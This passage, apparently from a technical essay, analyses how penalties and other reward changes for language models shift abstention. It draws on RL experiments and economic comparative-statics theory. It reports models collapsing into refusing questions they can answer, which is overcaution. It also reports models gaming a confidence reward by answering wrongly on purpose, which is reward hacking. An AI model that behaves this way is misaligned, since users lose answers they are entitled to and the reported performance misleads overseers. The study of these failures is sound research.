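In all 16 combinations of model, document setting and benchmark, the ternary reward led to fewer wrong answers, fewer right answers and more abstentions. Judging by the averages, only 12% to 22% of the answers that disappeared had been right. That is well below the 50% at which an answer becomes worth giving, so the losses look sensible.

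Designers can also push a model towards abstaining by rewarding abstention. If abstaining earns a reward of *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ). In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward of 1 for any response that retrieved web documents do not contradict, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so *a* = 1 and λ = 0, which puts the threshold at 1 and means that, under this reward alone, answering is never better than abstaining.

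Qwen3-8B was trained on prompts from real users and then tested on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

Training also included a KL penalty, which penalises departures from the original model's behaviour and can help explain why the model still answered so many questions. If the penalty has weight β, the exact optimum multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Right answers and abstentions get the same multiplier, so their ratio on each question stays the same, while wrong answers become less likely. If the original model is right 60% of the time on a question, wrong 36% and abstains 4%,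 removing all the wrong answers leaves it answering 94% of the time. If it is right 1% of the time, wrong 90% and abstains 9%, removing them leaves it abstaining 90% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the calculation shows how the original model's probabilities can determine how often the trained model answers when right answers and abstentions earn the same reward.

When Chen and colleagues lowered the weight on the KL penalty from 0.003 to 0.001, the model began to write very short, uninformative responses to open-ended prompts. A response with fewer claims is less likely to contradict a document.

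### Raising the penalty step by step

Comparing two rewards shows the effect of only one change in the reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B with each of several penalties, which is the nearest thing to a dose-response curve for this kind of reward error. They trained the models on 3,994 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each.

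| λ | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Abstentions rise and wrong answers fall at every step. The experimenters counted badly formatted responses as wrong and penalised them in proportion to λ. These responses fell from 1.59% to 0.21%, which explains part of the first drop in wrong answers.

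We can also check the size of the changes against the table. Going from λ = 5 to 10 raises the threshold from 83.3% to 90.9%, so the model should stop giving answers whose chance of being right lies between those values. Right answers fell by 18.96 points and wrong ones by 2.48, so about 88% of the lost answers were right, as the rule predicts. The same calculation gives 14% for the step from 0 to 1, where the range is 0% to 50%, and 83% for the step from 2 to 5, where it is 67% to 83%. The prediction fails for the step from 1 to 2, where the range is 50% to 67% but about 90% of the lost answers were right. However, that step removed only two points' worth of answers, and two separately trained models could easily differ by that much.

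Training with a badly chosen penalty lowers the score substantially. When scored with λ = 10, the model trained at λ = 10 averages 0.392 points per question, the one trained at λ = 5 averages 0.282, and the one trained without a penalty averages −0.202. But the model trained at the scoring penalty scores highest for only three of the five penalties. For the other two, a model trained at a neighbouring penalty scores highest.

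Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model was wrong about 15% of the time without a penalty and less than 2% of the time with a penalty of λ = 1. With λ = 20 it abstained on every puzzle, which scores zero. The model trained at λ = 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle under the λ = 20 scoring rule, so abstaining on everything was far from the best policy.

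### When the penalty changes what the model can answer

The threshold rule takes p as given, but training changes p. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of several rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, using Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Before training, the model answered 38.7% of them correctly and abstained on 6.0%. After training with λ = 0, it answered 56.3% correctly and never abstained. Correct answers to every question it used to skip would have raised its score only to 44.7%, so the remaining 11.6 points must come from training that improved its answers.

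The penalty affects which improvements raise the score most. A model that chooses well between answering and abstaining earns the larger of 0 and (1 + λ)p − λ on each question. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.3 points with no penalty, 0.2 with λ = 1 and nothing with λ = 3. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 points at the same three penalties. A high penalty therefore gives no reward for improving on questions that stay below the threshold, but a large one for becoming more reliable on questions that the model already usually gets right.

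This could break the prediction about direction. If a higher penalty makes the model more reliable, might it end up answering more? Over all questions together, it can't, provided training finds the best policy. None of the papers discussed here gives the following argument, but it is short. Let C and W be the shares of right and wrong answers under the best policy for λ, and C′ and W′ the shares under the best policy for a higher penalty λ′. Using λ instead of λ′ adds λ′ − λ points for every wrong answer. As with any fully optimised proxy, the model then collects at least as much of what the error rewards, so W ≥ W′, and raising the penalty can't increase wrong answers. Since the first policy is best for λ,

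C − λW ≥ C′ − λW′

This gives C − C′ ≥ λ(W − W′) ≥ 0, so the share of right answers can't rise either. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 1, so the share of abstentions can't fall. The argument holds however p changes, as long as the same policies can be reached under both penalties.

On a single question, the penalty can instead make right answers more common. In one of the logic puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues describe, the model trained without a penalty was wrong in 93.8% of attempts, so it was right in at most 6.2%. The model trained at λ = 1 was wrong in 9.4% of attempts and right in 42.2%, which is at least six times as often.

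A model can abstain more often without losing knowledge. Chen and colleagues' model could still produce the answers it had learned to withhold. When told that it had to answer, it got 20.6% of PopQA right, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% of GPQA, compared with 48.2%.

### Training that overshoots

These results assume that training finds the best policy, but often it doesn't. The trained model can then get either the size or the direction of the change wrong. For example, if the rule gives an abstention rate of 40% at λ = 3 and the trained model abstains on 90% of questions, the change is in the right direction but too large. The direction would be wrong if this model abstained less than one trained at λ = 1.

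Gao and colleagues found overshooting with the ternary reward. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell, often until the model abstained on everything. They call this the "abstention trap". It comes from GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same question, makes those that score above the group's average more likely and makes the others less likely. At the start of training, most of the groups from which the model can learn about abstaining contain abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. Abstentions score above average in all of these groups, so the model learns to abstain in general before it learns which questions it can answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that group.

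Their solution changes the reward for abstaining to 1 if no response in the group is right and −1 if at least one is. They also begin with a stage that rewards only right answers on part of the data. The results for Llama on Natural Questions were:

| Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Ternary (λ = 1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
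| Gao and colleagues' reward | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The last column shows each model's score under the ternary reward. The model trained on a different reward scored highest, so the ternary-trained model had not reached the optimum for its own reward, and it abstained too often.

Some of this difference probably comes from changed incentives, not just better training. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers. Under the new reward, the average reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1 for abstaining and 2p − 1 for answering, so answering is better whenever p is above about 0.2. The threshold under the ternary reward is 0.5, so the new reward favours answering more, and the new model did give more right answers and more wrong ones.

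Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, kept the ternary reward and added 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining, with p estimated from each group. If we treat this term as part of the reward, the threshold doesn't change, because 2p − 1 is greater than 1 − 2p exactly when p is above one half. The term only strengthens the incentives on either side of the threshold. The adjusted method was better than the plain ternary reward at recognising when to abstain on 17 of 31 test sets, about what we would expect from a change that doesn't affect the best policy.

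### Collapse on questions the model can answer

The most extreme overshooting is in the work of Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*. They proved that a penalty can drive a model towards refusing everything, including questions with p far above the threshold, under three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions.
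- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

For example, suppose λ = 3 and p is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest. The expected reward for answering is 0.8 on the first half and −2.6 on the second, which averages −0.9. The best policy is to answer only the first half. But if training first adjusts the model's general willingness to answer, it will lower that willingness on both halves.

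The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability s, both the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty back towards the original model are multiplied by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and about 0.001 when s is 0.001, so the penalty is weak when it's needed, after the model has almost stopped answering. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on the training curve.

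Che and colleagues saw this happen in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions that it could answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model stopped answering just as quickly, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer.

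Whether answering every question loses points on average may explain why some experiments overshoot and others don't. Gao and colleagues' untrained Llama gave 38.7% right answers and 55.3% wrong ones, so answering everything loses points at λ = 1. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, the unpenalised model was right on about 88% of the MATH problems, so answering everything gains points on average until λ reaches about 7.7. The only higher penalty they tried on MATH was 10, where abstentions jumped from 13% to 34%. On the logic puzzles, the unpenalised model was right 84% of the time, which puts the limit at about 5. The λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage before returning to 10%, and the λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on everything. I would not rely too heavily on this pattern, because the models were less accurate at the start of training than these figures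 suggest, so answering everything may have lost points for a while at lower penalties too.

In all these cases the penalty increased abstention, as predicted, but by too much. A different fault in training can make the penalty's size irrelevant. GRPO usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. In a group where half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong answers then score −1 and the abstentions 1, whether the penalty λ was 1 or 9. Che and colleagues showed that once answers become so rare that a group has at most one, the model behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the designer chose.

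Suppose λ = 9 and p = 0.7. The model should abstain because the threshold is 0.9, but training now pushes it to answer because 0.7 is above one half. A designer who raised λ from 1 to 9 to stop such guesses would see no effect. This fault did not appear in Wei and colleagues' experiments because they used λ = 1, or in Mohamadi and colleagues' because they used a version of GRPO without the division.

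### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Training a new model for every penalty is expensive, and stating the penalty in the prompt would be easier. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models trained by other companies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. They offered "I don't know" as an option and said that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained. GPT-4o did respond to the penalty on GPQA, where its abstentions rose from 4.91% to 20.76%. The theorem does not cover these tests because it concerns the reward a model optimises, which need not include a penalty stated in a prompt.

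A designer can make the user's requested confidence part of the reward by varying the penalty for wrong answers during training and stating the penalty each time. If the user asks for a confidence of at least t, the matching penalty is λ = t/(1 − t), so a target of 0.9 gives λ = 9. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model this way on MATH, its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty but varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier and found almost no response to the stated penalty.

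He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame such failures largely on dividing by the standard deviation, which hides the difference between targets. When they put the division back into their own method, the model abstained about equally often at every target. The division can't be the whole explanation, because Mohamadi and colleagues' model responded weakly even without it.

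The scale of the rewards also affects training. Penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1, so questions with high targets can dominate training. Multiplying all the payoffs for a target by 1 − t caps the penalty at 1 without moving the threshold or affecting single crossing. When trained on the scaled rewards throughout, the model failed to distinguish the targets. With the unscaled rewards, it learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. He and colleagues therefore started with the unscaled rewards and moved gradually to the scaled ones.

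The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes are in the right direction, but accuracy was about 9 points short of the highest target. The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of obscure facts. Its accuracy there fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, almost the same as for a model trained with no penalty.

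### Asking for a confidence instead

Another option is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, then withhold the answers below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff on a fixed set of answers can only withhold more of them, so the direction of the change is known in advance. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because the model never samples abstention during training, so it can't collapse into abstaining.

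The predicted size of the change can still be wrong if the reported confidences are inaccurate. In a comparison on MATH by Mohamadi and colleagues, a confidence cutoff of 0.91 gave 42.7% right answers and 2.6% wrong ones, while the model trained directly at λ = 10 gave 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong.

Rewarding confidence can also encourage a model to lower p. Suppose the reward is −(c − y)², where c is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best report is c = p, which earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 when p = 0.3. But a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the reward favours giving up on hard questions. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploit rewards with this flaw on realistic datasets. Adding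 1 for a right answer fixes the flaw, because the average reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p. The abstention reward doesn't have it, because a higher p can't lower what the model earns.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that all have the same best report, c = p, but penalise mistakes unequally. Some take away more for a confidence that is 0.1 too high than for one that is 0.1 too low, and others do the opposite. A perfect optimiser would report p under all of them, so the theorem predicts no difference. A real model can't report p exactly, and it can earn more reward by erring on the side with the smaller penalty. The trained models tended to do this, and those that lost less for overconfidence were more overconfident than the others.

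## A safe bet and a risky bet when the odds are unknown

A higher penalty for wrong answers makes a language model abstain more, whatever its chance of being right. The effects of other payoff changes are harder to predict. If a designer raises both the reward for success and the penalty for failure, the effect can depend on how likely the agent thinks failure is, which the designer may not know. Designers therefore benefit from knowing which changes make the safer action more attractive whatever the agent believes.

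Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions without knowing whether the state of the world is bad or good.

| Action | Payoff in the bad state | Payoff in the good state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 6 |
| Risky | 0 | 10 |

Let D be the amount by which the safe action beats the risky one in the bad state, and U the amount by which the risky action beats the safe one in the good state. Both are 4 here. If the bad state has probability p, an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the safe action when pD ≥ (1 − p)U, which means

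p ≥ U/(D + U)

The threshold in this example is 1/2. A lower threshold means a more cautious agent, because it then plays safe at every belief where it did before and at some others too. If a change in payoffs turns the margins into D′ and U′, the threshold falls or stays the same exactly when

D′/D ≥ U′/U

So D, the safe action's margin in the bad state, has to grow by at least as large a factor as U, the risky action's margin in the good state. If the risky action pays 14 in the good state instead of 10, U doubles and D stays the same, so the threshold rises to 2/3. An agent that thinks the bad state has a 60% chance then switches from safe to risky. If the risky action also pays −6 in the bad state instead of 0, D grows by a factor of 2.5 while U only doubles, so the threshold falls to 4/9.

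Comparing the changes in points instead of factors can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble for a sure 0 or accept it and either win 1 point or lose 20. It declines if the chance of losing is above 1/21. Raising the loss to 30 and the win to 2 adds 10 points to the loss and only 1 to the win, but the threshold rises to 1/16. The agent accepts riskier gambles because the win doubles while the loss grows by only half.

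With more than two states, the condition must hold for every pair of a bad state, where the safe action is better, and a good state, where the risky action is better. There is then a number k such that the change multiplies every bad-state margin by at least k and every good-state margin by at most k. If the safe action was better on average before the change, it remains better afterwards. If the condition fails for one pair, an agent that considers only those two states possible can switch from the safe action to the risky one.

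### Which action counts as safer

In this example, it is easy to see which action deserves to be called safe. Pease and Whitmeyer give a test for less obvious cases. Under their definition, more beliefs favour the safer action as the decision-maker becomes more risk averse, meaning that each extra point adds less and less to the decision-maker's utility. They prove that one action is safer than another if and only if, for every state where the first action is better and every state where the second is,

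- the second action pays at least as much when it is the better choice as the first does when it is the better choice
- the first action pays at least as much when it is the worse choice as the second does when it is the worse choice.

The payoffs 4 and 6 pass this test because they both lie between 0 and 10.

The test works because a concave function from points to utility, whose slope never rises, multiplies the bad-state margin by at least as large a factor as the good-state margin. The factor is the function's average slope between 0 and 4 for the bad-state margin and between 6 and 10 for the good-state margin, and the slope is no greater in the higher range. With a square root, for example, D becomes 2 and U about 0.71, so the threshold falls from 50% to 26%.

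Pease and Whitmeyer also show that one action is safer than another, by their definition, exactly when the two satisfy single crossing under every belief. For a given belief, each action has a curve showing the probability that its payoff is v or less. Single crossing means that, as v rises, the safer action's curve starts at or below the other's and crosses it at most once. Older results used this property to compare two lotteries with known odds.

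A sure payoff is safer than any action that sometimes beats it and sometimes falls short of it, so abstaining for a sure 0 is safer than answering. In one of Pease and Whitmeyer's examples, an employee can report wrongdoing, which brings a fixed personal loss but guarantees an investigation that benefits everyone, or stay silent and hope that a colleague reports it. Surprisingly, reporting is safer under this definition because its payoff is certain, though it might not be if the employee didn't know how severe the retaliation would be.

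The relation isn't always transitive, so one action can be safer than a second, and the second safer than a third, without the first being safer than the third. But it ranks all the actions if the states are ordered from bad to good, no action has a lower payoff in a better state, and any riskier action that has at least as high a payoff as a safer one in some state also does in every better state. A designer can then use this ranking in the Milgrom–Shannon theorem.

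### Reward clipping

Developers often clip rewards, replacing anything outside a fixed range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest end of that range. This stops a few very large rewards from destabilising training. The economists cited here do not discuss clipping, but the condition on margins shows how it affects a single choice.

An agent can accept a gamble that wins 1 point or loses 20, or decline it for a sure 0. Clipping reduces D from 20 to 1 and leaves U at 1, so the agent declines only if the chance of losing is above 1/2, rather than above 1/21. If that chance is 40%, the agent accepts because the clipped reward averages 0.2 points, although the true reward averages −7.4.

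Clipping makes the agent too cautious if the gamble wins 20 or loses 1. The agent should decline only if the chance of losing is above 20/21, but after clipping it declines whenever that chance is above 1/2. In general, if a gamble wins x or loses y, clipping at ±c multiplies the win by min(1, c/x) and the loss by min(1, c/y), so it shrinks the larger amount by at least as great a proportion as the smaller one. When the alternative is a sure 0, clipping can therefore only make an agent bolder about gambles that could lose more than they win, and more cautious about gambles that could win more than they lose.

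This rule may not predict the direction of change for gambles with more than two outcomes. Suppose a gamble can give a reward of 1, 50 or −20. An agent that rules out the 50 becomes bolder after clipping, while an agent that rules out the 1 becomes more cautious. A designer who doesn't know what the agent believes can't predict which way its behaviour will change.

The prediction is more robust if the designer clips only the losses. A floor on rewards has a slope of 0 below the floor and 1 above it, so it is convex, whereas a risk-averse utility function is concave. By the same argument about slopes, a floor can never make an action more attractive relative to one that is riskier in Pease and Whitmeyer's sense, and a ceiling can never make it less attractive.

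A floor can have an extreme effect when the safe action also loses points. Suppose the safe action loses 2 points for certain and the risky one wins 1 or loses 20. The agent should take the safe action if the risky one has more than a 1/7 chance of losing. With a floor at −1, the safe action loses 1 point and the risky one wins or loses 1, so the agent never has a reason to play safe, however likely the risky action is to lose.

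Dividing all rewards by 20 would also keep the original gamble within the range, and the threshold would stay at 1/21. Clipping applies to the reward at each step, so it shrinks a single loss of 20 points to 1 but doesn't affect losses of 1 point spread over 20 steps.

### When the agent's attitude to risk is also unknown

An agent that maximises expected reward is risk-neutral about reward. But designers often describe outcomes in money or minutes, and reward may rise more slowly at higher amounts, which makes the agent risk-averse in those units. If the designer doesn't know the shape of that relationship, the condition on margins isn't enough.

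In *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, Whitmeyer asks which changes in payoffs lead to a safer choice for every belief and every risk-averse utility function. He considers states that run from bad to good and changes that preserve the order of the payoffs, both between actions in each state and between states for each action. With two actions, the choice never becomes riskier if and only if the payoffs are "made steeper", which requires three conditions for every bad state and every good state:

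1. The risky action pays no more than before in the bad state.
2. The safe action pays no less than before in the good state.
3. D′/D ≥ U′/U, with two adjustments. If the safe action's payoff in the bad state has risen, we use its old payoff to calculate D′. If the risky action's payoff in the good state has fallen, we use its new payoff to calculate U as well as U′.

The adjustments are needed because a very risk-averse agent may care little about changes to payoffs that are already high. In the following table, one agent maximises expected reward, while the other counts each point above 4 as a tenth of a point. Each pair lists the payoff in the bad state first, and the last two columns show the probability of the bad state at which each agent switches to the safe action.

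| Change | Safe pays | Risky pays | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6 | 0, 10 | 50% | 9% |
| Larger win | 4, 6 | 0, 14 | 67% | 17% |
| Larger win and larger loss | 4, 6 | −6, 14 | 44% | 7% |
| Better safe payoff in the bad state and slightly larger win | 5.5, 6 | 0, 11 | 48% | 11% |
| 5 points added to everything | 9, 11 | 5, 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points deducted from everything | −1, 1 | −5, 5 | 50% | 44% |

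The larger win and loss together meet all three conditions, and both agents become more cautious. Combining the better safe payoff with the slightly larger win makes the risk-neutral agent more cautious but the risk-averse agent bolder. The risk-averse agent gets little from the 1.5 extra points in the bad state because they are above 4, so the larger win matters more to it.

The last two rows show why a uniform bonus or deduction gives no robust prediction. Adding 5 points lifts every payoff above 4, so the agent values each point of difference between payoffs equally and behaves like the risk-neutral agent. Deducting 5 points brings almost every payoff below 4, which has nearly the same effect. Both changes make this agent bolder. For an agent that discounts only points above 12, adding 5 points would instead lower the threshold from 50% to about 25%. A uniform bonus violates the first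 of Whitmeyer's conditions, and a uniform deduction violates the second.

His insurance example shows how demanding the conditions are. Suppose a person can insure against a possible loss at a fixed price per unit of cover. If the price or the possible loss changes, we can be sure they won't buy less cover only if the price hasn't risen and the loss hasn't shrunk. If the loss shrinks even slightly, no price cut is large enough to guarantee this for every belief and every degree of risk aversion.

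### More than two actions

With more than two actions, it is enough to make every pair of actions steeper. An action of intermediate risk is the risky one in some pairs and the safe one in others, so its reward generally must not rise in bad states or fall in good ones.

Whitmeyer also proves a weaker condition that any such change must meet. For each pair of states, we leave out any action if another does at least as well in both states and better in at least one. Among the remaining actions, all but the safest must give no more reward than before in the worse state, and all but the riskiest must give no less than before in the better state. This condition doesn't involve comparing how much the margins grow.

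The weaker condition isn't sufficient. We can add to the original example a medium action that pays 3 in the bad state and 8 in the good state. A risk-neutral agent then chooses the risky action if p is below 2/5, the safe action if p is above 2/3 and the medium action in between. Raising the medium action's payoff in the good state from 8 to 9 meets the weaker condition, but makes that action best for any p between 1/4 and 3/4. As a result, an agent with p = 0.7 moves from safe to medium, while an agent with p = 0.3 moves from risky to medium.

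In a problem with two states, a designer can avoid this by changing only the bad-state payoffs and deducting at least as much from each riskier action as from any safer one. The margins between actions then never shrink in the bad state and stay the same in the good state, so every pair of actions passes the test.

### Averaging over uncertain states

The condition on margins is part of a more general answer to when averaging preserves single crossing. Suppose that when the agent knows the state, raising a parameter t can move it from the safe action to the risky one but never back. This might not hold when the agent doesn't know the state. For example, suppose the risky action's advantage over the safe one is −1 in one state and 2 in the other, and raising t changes these to −3 and 2.5. The better action in each state stays the same, but if the states are equally likely, the average advantage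 falls from 0.5 to −0.25, and an agent that doesn't know the state moves from risky to safe.

Quah and Strulovici's condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, rules this out. Whenever the advantage is a negative number f in one state and a positive number h in another, the ratio −f/h must not rise as t rises. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The condition is necessary because we can choose odds that make the average advantage exactly zero at the lower value of t. Single crossing then requires the average to be at least zero at the higher value, which is true exactly when the ratio hasn't risen. Since −f is D and h is U, the condition is D′/D ≤ U′/U. This is the inequality from the start of this section, reversed because we are now asking when the agent becomes bolder.

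An error that doesn't reduce the risky action's advantage in any state can't reduce its average advantage, so it passes automatically. The difficulty usually comes from curved utility functions. Quah and Strulovici consider a firm whose marginal cost falls. If the firm knows the demand, it produces at least as much as before. If demand is uncertain and the firm's utility isn't linear in profit, they need further assumptions to reach the same conclusion, including that the firm becomes less averse to a given risk as it gets richer.

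Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, explain why this condition resembles the results on risk aversion. A person who becomes more risk averse never switches from a sure outcome to a gamble. The sure outcome's advantage over the gamble is an average of its advantages over each of the gamble's possible outcomes. So a person becomes more risk averse as a parameter rises exactly when all such averages have single crossing, and Quah and Strulovici's theorem gives the condition for that. Curello and colleagues also restore the requirement, lost from the 2012 statement of the theorem through a typo, that the advantage must have single crossing in each state separately.

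In other problems, the payoffs stay the same and the odds change. Athey (2002) studied what must be true of payoffs and probabilities for predictions about direction to hold, in *Monotone comparative statics under uncertainty*. Better odds do not always lead to bolder choices. Suppose the delivery robot's advantage from crossing the square instead of taking the towpath is −1 in a storm, −4 in rain and 2 in clear weather. If the robot puts the probabilities at 55%, 5% and 40%, the square is better by 0.05 points on average. If the forecast improves to 20%, 40% and 40%, the towpath is better by 1 point on average, because a storm is now less likely but rain, when the square is at its worst, is more likely.

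We can rule this out by requiring the new forecast to multiply each state's probability by a factor that never falls as the weather improves. Here the factors are about 0.36 for a storm, 8 for rain and 1 for clear weather, so the requirement fails. When it holds, every state where the square is better gets at least as large a factor as every state where it's worse. So if the square was better on average under the old forecast, it's still better under the new one.

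### When the agent may face any lottery

A designer may also not know which lotteries the agent will have to choose between. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, ask when an agent's preference between any two lotteries changes direction at most once as a parameter θ rises. They prove that this requires the utility of each outcome a to have the form

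u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ)

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and their relative importance shifts in one direction as θ rises. If θ has a lowest and a highest value, this means that every agent's preferences are a mixture of the preferences at the two extremes, with more weight on the upper extreme as θ rises.

A proxy reward r + εg has this form, with ε as the parameter. The difference in expected reward between two lotteries is linear in ε, so it crosses zero at most once. An agent that fully optimises such a proxy moves towards lotteries with a higher average g, which aren't necessarily safer.

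*Convex Choice* extends this kind of result to several parameters.

*Convex Choice* (2024) shows that, under some regularity conditions, utility must be a sum in which the parameters act as weights, unless preferences effectively vary along only one dimension. Two errors that add up, as in r + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂, have this form, so a policy that is best at two combinations of error sizes is also best at every combination on the straight line between them.

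Most other ways of changing a reward do not qualify. Kartik and colleagues show that if the parameter is a target's position and the penalty is a power of the agent's distance from it, only squared distance qualifies. Changing the discount factor can also fail, because a patient agent and an impatient one may both prefer one stream of rewards while an agent in between prefers another.

Even the increasing-differences condition isn't enough. *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 9 − (2 − θ)³ and 12θ + 4, where θ is between 0 and 2. The gain from each higher outcome over each lower one rises with θ. The agent chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an equal chance of the lowest or the highest.

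| θ | Middle outcome for certain | Equal chance of lowest and highest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 5.625 | 5 | certainty |
| 1.5 | 8.875 | 11 | gamble |

The agent's choice depends on whether the gain from the lowest to the middle outcome is larger than the gain from the middle to the highest. Both gains rise with θ, but at different rates, so which one is larger can change twice as θ increases.

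The same can happen when a designer raises a clipping limit. Suppose a gamble has a 45% chance of winning 1 point, a 45% chance of losing 3 and a 10% chance of winning 10, and declining it pays 0. With rewards clipped at ±1, the gamble is worth 0.1 points on average, so the agent accepts. At ±3, the clipped reward counts the full loss but only 3 of the 10 points from the large win, so the average falls to −0.6 and the agent declines. At ±10, nothing is clipped, so the average is 0.1 again and the agent accepts.

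## Several qualities competing for one budget of effort

An agent that writes answers or code has to divide limited effort among qualities such as accuracy, clarity and speed, and its reward may measure only some of them. If a reward for medical advice doesn't measure whether an answer makes an emergency clear, the agent has a reason to put its effort into other qualities. More effort on the unmeasured qualities counts as safer here, assuming that neglecting them could do harm.

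When there are only two qualities and the agent always uses its full budget, it makes a single ordered choice of how much effort to give the measured quality, where less is safer. The rest goes to the other quality. Over-rewarding the measured quality can then only increase its share of the effort. With three or more qualities, the choice has several parts, and the budget causes a problem.

### Why a budget breaks the lattice theorem

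Topkis's theorem requires that if the agent can choose two allocations, it can also choose their componentwise maximum and minimum. With a budget of 3, the agent can choose (3, 0) or (0, 3), but not their maximum, (3, 3), which requires 6 units of effort. The proof compares the agent's best choice with this maximum, so it fails when the maximum exceeds the budget.

The conclusion can fail too. Suppose effort e on a quality produces 2√e of it, and the true reward is the sum of two qualities. With a budget of 3 units of effort, each quality gets 1.5. An error then multiplies the reward for the first quality by 1.2 and for the second by 3. The qualities don't conflict in the reward, and the error increases the reward for effort on both, so without the budget the theorem would rule out a fall in either. With the budget, effort on the first quality falls to about 0.41.

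A change in the budget causes the same difficulty. The agent can choose (0, 3) with a budget of 3 and (4, 0) with a budget of 4, but their upper bound, (4, 3), requires 7 units of effort, so the strong set order doesn't rank the larger budget above the smaller one. *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah, 2007) develops a weaker order that does. It uses a pair of swaps that stay within each budget instead of upper and lower bounds. The agent could swap (0, 3) for (3, 0) under the smaller budget and (4, 0) for (1, 3) under the larger one. Quah's supplement draws these four points as a leaning parallelogram, where the older theory uses a rectangle.

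The objective must meet a matching condition. If (0, 3) is at least as good as (3, 0), then (1, 3) must be at least as good as (4, 0), and the same must hold for every other parallelogram of this kind. An agent that chose (0, 3) under the smaller budget then has no reason to prefer (4, 0) to (1, 3) under the larger one, so a bigger budget never reduces effort on the second quality. Any objective that is supermodular and has diminishing returns when the other qualities rise together meets this condition.

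This result covers a change in the budget, but a reward error changes the objective. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) extends Quah's theory to changes in the objective, for any fixed set of feasible choices. Its condition is demanding. If one allocation has more of quality i than another and is at least as good, it must stay at least as good after the change, however the two differ otherwise.

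An error meets this condition if it depends only on quality i and never falls as that quality rises. Quah's earlier working paper proves the result for this case directly, without any assumption about the feasible set. So if the error had only multiplied the first weight by 1.2, effort on that quality could not have fallen. It fell because the error also raised the second weight by much more.

### From teachers' pay to reward models

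Economists studied this problem in people first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

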